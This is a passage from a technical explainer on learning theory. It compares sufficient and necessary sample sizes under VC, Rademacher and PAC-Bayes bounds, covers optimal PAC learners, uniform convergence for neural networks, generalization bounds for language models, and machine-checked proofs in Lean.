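We can now compare necessary and sufficient numbers for d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. In the general case, we use the VC formula and apply McDiarmid's inequality once to the sum of D₊ and the sampling error of the best function g. This gives about 122,000 examples. For a perfect fit, Hanneke quotes a classical bound by Blumer and colleagues, which holds for every function in F that makes no training errors:

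R(f) ≤ (2/n) ( d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ) )

It gives 4,852 examples, fewer than the 7,085 from the relative deviation bound.

Both calculations contain a logarithm of n that the optimal orders lack. Proofs that remove it have larger constants. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives an explicit sample size of 2¹⁶(d + ln(2/δ))/ε² for empirical risk minimisation in the general case. Hanneke's sample size for the zero-error case is 1800(d + ln(18/δ))/ε.

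| Examples for d = 10, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 | Some function has zero error | General case |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for every learner | 88 | about 2,160 |
| Sufficient, with a logarithm | 4,852 | about 122,000 |
| Sufficient, with the optimal order | about 630,000 | about 401 million |

The usable upper bounds are about 55 times the lower bounds. Hanneke's guarantee improves on the classical one only when n/d exceeds about 10⁴⁷³. He acknowledges that his constants are large and suggests that reducing them by more than a factor of ten may require a different analysis.

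### Is empirical risk minimisation itself optimal?

In the general case, a learner that minimises training error needs no more samples than the best possible learner, up to a constant factor. This does not hold when some function in F has zero error, because many functions may fit the sample perfectly and the learner may pick a bad one. Suppose there are 199 equally likely inputs whose true labels are all 0, and F contains every function that outputs 1 on at most ten of them, so d = 10. If at least ten inputs are missing from the sample, a badly designed minimiser can output 1 on ten of the missing inputs. It then makes no training errors, but its risk is 10/199, just above 0.05.

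Seeing all but a few of the inputs is a version of the coupon collector's problem and takes about (d/ε) ln(1/ε) draws, which explains the extra logarithm. At 750 examples, the probability that ten or more inputs are still unseen is above 1%, so the classical figure of 4,852 is less than seven times what this minimiser needs. Much of the gap between 4,852 and 88 is therefore due to a real weakness of empirical risk minimisation.

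Hanneke's learner avoids the weakness by training classifiers on many overlapping parts of the sample and returning their majority vote. The vote is wrong only on inputs that many of the classifiers get wrong. If one classifier is wrong on a sizeable set of inputs, the data it did not use will probably contain examples from that set, and a classifier trained on those examples will do well on the set.

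Later work simplified the method. According to *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024), Larsen showed in 2023 that random subsamples work as well as Hanneke's carefully designed ones, which makes the old heuristic of bagging optimal. Aden-Ali and colleagues split the sample into three equal parts, train a classifier on each and take the majority vote. They proved that its mean error has the optimal order and conjectured that the same holds with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026). Their constant is 10⁷, so the guarantee in our example requires a sample of 2.9 billion. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) constructs another optimal learner and bounds its training and prediction times.

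Between the two cases lie problems whose best risk R(g) is small but positive. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that any learner restricted to functions in F, including the empirical risk minimiser, can have an excess risk larger than the optimum by a factor of order √ln(1/R(g)). In sample size this is a factor of ln(1/R(g)), or 4.6 when the best risk is 1%. Their own learner looks for pairs of nearly optimal classifiers that often disagree, then trains one classifier for the inputs on which they disagree and another for the rest. A power of ln(n/d) remained in its bound. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed it in August 2026 and so matched the lower bound at every value of R(g):

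R(f̂) − R(g) is at most of order √( R(g)(d + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n

Here f̂ is the learner's output, which need not belong to F. The constant in front is 2 × 10⁸. With R(g) = 0.01 and the other values as before, the guarantee requires about 3 × 10¹⁸ examples.

Researchers are still studying which other assumptions change the order. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) reaches the general order for classes whose functions may be undefined on some inputs. Ben-David and colleagues study noiseless labels from a function outside F. If no two functions in F differ on more than K inputs, the required number of samples is at most of order K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε, apart from logarithms and the confidence terms. Their learner minimises the empirical risk and memorises the label of every input it has seen. If K is infinite, the order is again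 1/ε², even without noise.

The guarantees for these optimal learners don't help in choosing a sample size, because at any realistic size they require far more data than the older bounds. The learners may still work well in practice.

### Measuring the slack by simulation

To find out how loose a bound is for one problem, we can simulate it:

1. Choose a distribution for which we can calculate true risks, or estimate them on a very large separate test set.
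2. Draw many samples of size n, train on each, and record the share of runs that succeed.
3. Repeat for other values of n and compare each share with the guaranteed probability.

*Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) proposes a theory of how fast the failure probability falls as the sample size n grows, with the deviation held fixed.

After 299 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1%. Confirming a failure probability below one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million runs without a failure. We also have to decide whether success means a small D₊, which is what the bound guarantees, or a low risk for the function that training returns.

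Threshold functions show how much this distinction matters, and they are simple enough that we can calculate the result without a simulation. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and every true label is 0. A threshold function outputs 1 below its cut-off, so its risk equals the cut-off. The learner picks the largest cut-off that fits the sample, just below the smallest input, which is the worst choice an empirical risk minimiser can make. The guarantee in the table uses the exact Rademacher complexity, about 0.80/√n, with McDiarmid's inequality and t = 0.05.

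| n | Guaranteed probability | D₊ below 0.05 | Risk of learned function below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0.41 | 0.994 |
| 400 | none | 0.87 | above 0.99999 |
| 900 | none | 0.989 | above 0.99999 |
| 1,600 | 0.28 | 0.9997 | above 0.99999 |
| 2,500 | 0.81 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 |
| 3,600 | 0.98 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 |

For 99% confidence, the VC formula with d = 1 gives 15,008 examples and the exact complexity gives 3,877. D₊ actually stays below 0.05 from about 915 examples, and the learned function's risk is below 0.05 from only 90. This last reduction, a factor of ten, is the largest and comes from guaranteeing one function instead of all of them. The bound of Blumer and colleagues uses the perfect fit and gives 789. The lower bound of 88 is almost the same as the 90 examples actually needed here.

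Published experiments also show a large gap between the computed and needed sample sizes. In Riondato and Upfal's tests, the observed errors were a tenth of those allowed. Sampling errors shrink as 1/√n, so this suggests that a hundredth of the sample might have been enough. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) cites experiments by Cohn and Tesauro from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than the worst-case theory predicts.

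The proof with the biased coins suggests why. Its hardest bias is 0.75√(d/n), so the worst distribution changes with n. In a real problem, the distribution and its bias β stay fixed as the sample grows, so the probability of a wrong vote falls exponentially with n.

### Large neural networks

For large neural networks, the bound is usually uninformative. In 2016, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of standard image collections with random ones, and ordinary deep networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly. With two classes, this in effect measures Rademacher complexity. A network that fits a fraction *a* of random labels has a correlation of 2*a* − 1 with the signs, and the complexity of its 0–1 losses is half of that. At *a* = 0.99 the complexity is 0.49, so the bound on the mean deviation is 0.98, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

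This conclusion holds even if training is imperfect, because an optimiser that fails to find the best fit gives an underestimate of the complexity. A sharper proof would not change it, because the reverse inequality from desymmetrisation shows that some functions in the class do have large deviations.

Bounding the deviation only over the functions that gradient descent returns on real labels can fail too. This smaller set may exclude the functions that memorise random labels, but the bound can still be far too large. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives examples in which every classifier in the set has a test error below some small ε, yet a two-sided uniform bound over the set exceeds 1 − ε.

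A simplified linear example shows how this can happen. Each input has a signal coordinate equal to ys, where y is the label and s² = 1/(2n), and a noise vector of length about 1 in 100n dimensions. One step of gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. We can work out the margin y w·x in three cases:

- On a new input, the signal contributes 1/2 and the noise about ±0.1, so errors are rarer than one in a million.
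- On a training input, the noise vector also matches its own copy inside w, which adds 1 and makes the margin about 3/2.
- On a training input with its noise reversed, the same match subtracts 1 and makes the margin about −1/2, so the classifier is wrong.

Reversing the noise in the whole sample gives a sample exactly as likely as the original, but the classifier trained on the original misclassifies every point in it. So for nearly every sample, the set of classifiers that gradient descent can return includes one with a true error near 0 and an empirical error of 1. The two-sided deviation is close to 1 however we shrink the set.

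The misleading classifier looks worse on the sample than it is. A guarantee for the learned function needs only D₊, which measures how much better a classifier can look on the sample than it is. D₊ is tiny here because every classifier in the set has a low risk, but we could use that fact only if we already knew the risks were low. The Rademacher bound doesn't help, because 2R bounds the mean of D₋ as well as the mean of D₊, and the mean of D₋ is close to 1, so 2R must be too.

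Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020). They accept that the learned classifier may not belong to any fixed class with a small two-sided deviation. They propose comparing it with a surrogate that does belong to such a class, and bounding the difference in risk between the two separately. In the linear example, deleting the noise part of w leaves a single fixed classifier that uses only the signal, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound its risk. The learned classifier disagrees with this surrogate on fewer than one new input in a million.

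Uniform convergence can therefore still serve as one step of a proof. The other step requires knowing which part of the weights is noise and how that noise behaves on new inputs. In the example we know both by construction, but it is not clear how to find them out for a trained image classifier. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), also qualifies the negative result by noting that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

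*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution, even when it is necessary for learning a class under every distribution. This failure therefore does not contradict the lower bounds for VC classes.

### What non-empty bounds for language models use instead

Most of the recent bounds that do guarantee something for large models charge less for functions that were plausible before training. Suppose we fix in advance a probability p(f) for every function in a countable class. If f gets a share p(f) of the failure probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ every f satisfies

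R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + b√( (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The bound no longer depends on the size of the class, and it increases only slightly for a function that we expected. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to randomised models, whose weights are drawn from a probability distribution. These bounds grow with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved this distribution from the prior, a distribution fixed in advance.

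*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies such bounds to the choice of a prompt for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ prompts of length 20. If all of them have the same prior probability, bounding the one-sided deviation by 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 44,200 examples. If the prior instead gives more probability to sensible text, and the chosen prompt has probability e⁻⁴⁰, about 8,900 are enough. The prior must not depend on the examples used in the bound.

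Compression works similarly, because a model that fits into few bits is one of relatively few possible models. Lowering the precision of the weights doesn't reduce the count enough on its own. A model with 7 billion weights of two bits each takes 14 billion bits, and the finite-class bound would need 1.9 trillion independent examples for the same deviation. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes a bound for the language model LLaMA2 that combines two-bit weights with fine-tuning and other techniques. According to the paper, such guarantees cover the compressed model and may not hold for the original. Many PAC-Bayes bounds likewise cover only a network with randomized weights.

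*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the features active inside it instead of its weights. The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next token. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits for GPT-2 Small and 17.97 for Gemma-2B.

| Model | Measured loss | Bound, 32,000 calibration samples | Bound, 200,000 calibration samples | Uniform guessing |
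|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 20.11 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 15.42 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

With 200,000 samples, both bounds are better than guessing but still about twice the measured loss. For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss is equivalent to choosing among 165 equally likely tokens, and the bound is equivalent to choosing among about 29,000. The larger model has the better bound.

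Work on such guarantees now extends to newer training methods, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Unlike the older bounds, the final value of these guarantees depends on the trained model, so nobody knows it before collecting the data, which makes them less useful for planning.

### Machine-checked proofs

Checking the proofs by computer is attractive because published constants and signs contain errors. Sonoda and colleagues formalised the Rademacher bound in Lean, along with the complexity bounds for linear functions, Massart's lemma and Dudley's entropy integral. The work took more than two years and was done mostly by hand. From mid-2025 language models helped with routine steps, but they could not reliably construct whole proofs. In early 2026 a different Zhang and colleagues released a much larger Lean library on the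 same area of probability, with many definitions and proofs generated by AI.

Checking also exposed a condition that textbooks leave implicit. The step from countable to uncountable classes requires each function's true mean, as well as its value on every example, to depend continuously on the parameter. Sonoda and colleagues found no standard text that states all the conditions for this step.

Other teams have worked on related results. Bagnall and Stewart proved a bound for finite classes in the proof assistant Coq in 2019 and used it to certify small neural networks. In 2025 Hirata formalised the no-free-lunch theorem, a basic limit on what any learner can guarantee, in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The blueprint of the *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* includes the lower bound of order d/ε.

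A checked proof establishes that the theorem follows from its definitions and hypotheses. Checking would have caught the plus sign in Kamp and colleagues' lemma or the missing factor of 2 in *ABRA*, but it does not make a bound sharp. The Lean theorem uses the complexity with absolute values and a constant b that limits the size of the losses, not their range. For the running example with t = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it gives 19,796 examples, while the two-sided calculation by hand gives 5,264, and both numbers are valid. The checked proof also does not cover the algebra that turns the theorem into a sample size, unless someone formalises that too.

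Lean also cannot check whether the theorem fits the data. Sonoda and colleagues define a sample as n separate draws from one distribution, so independence is part of the definition and is not listed as a hypothesis. Someone with 5,000 images from 50 patients could check every listed hypothesis, find no violation, and still wrongly set n to 5,000.
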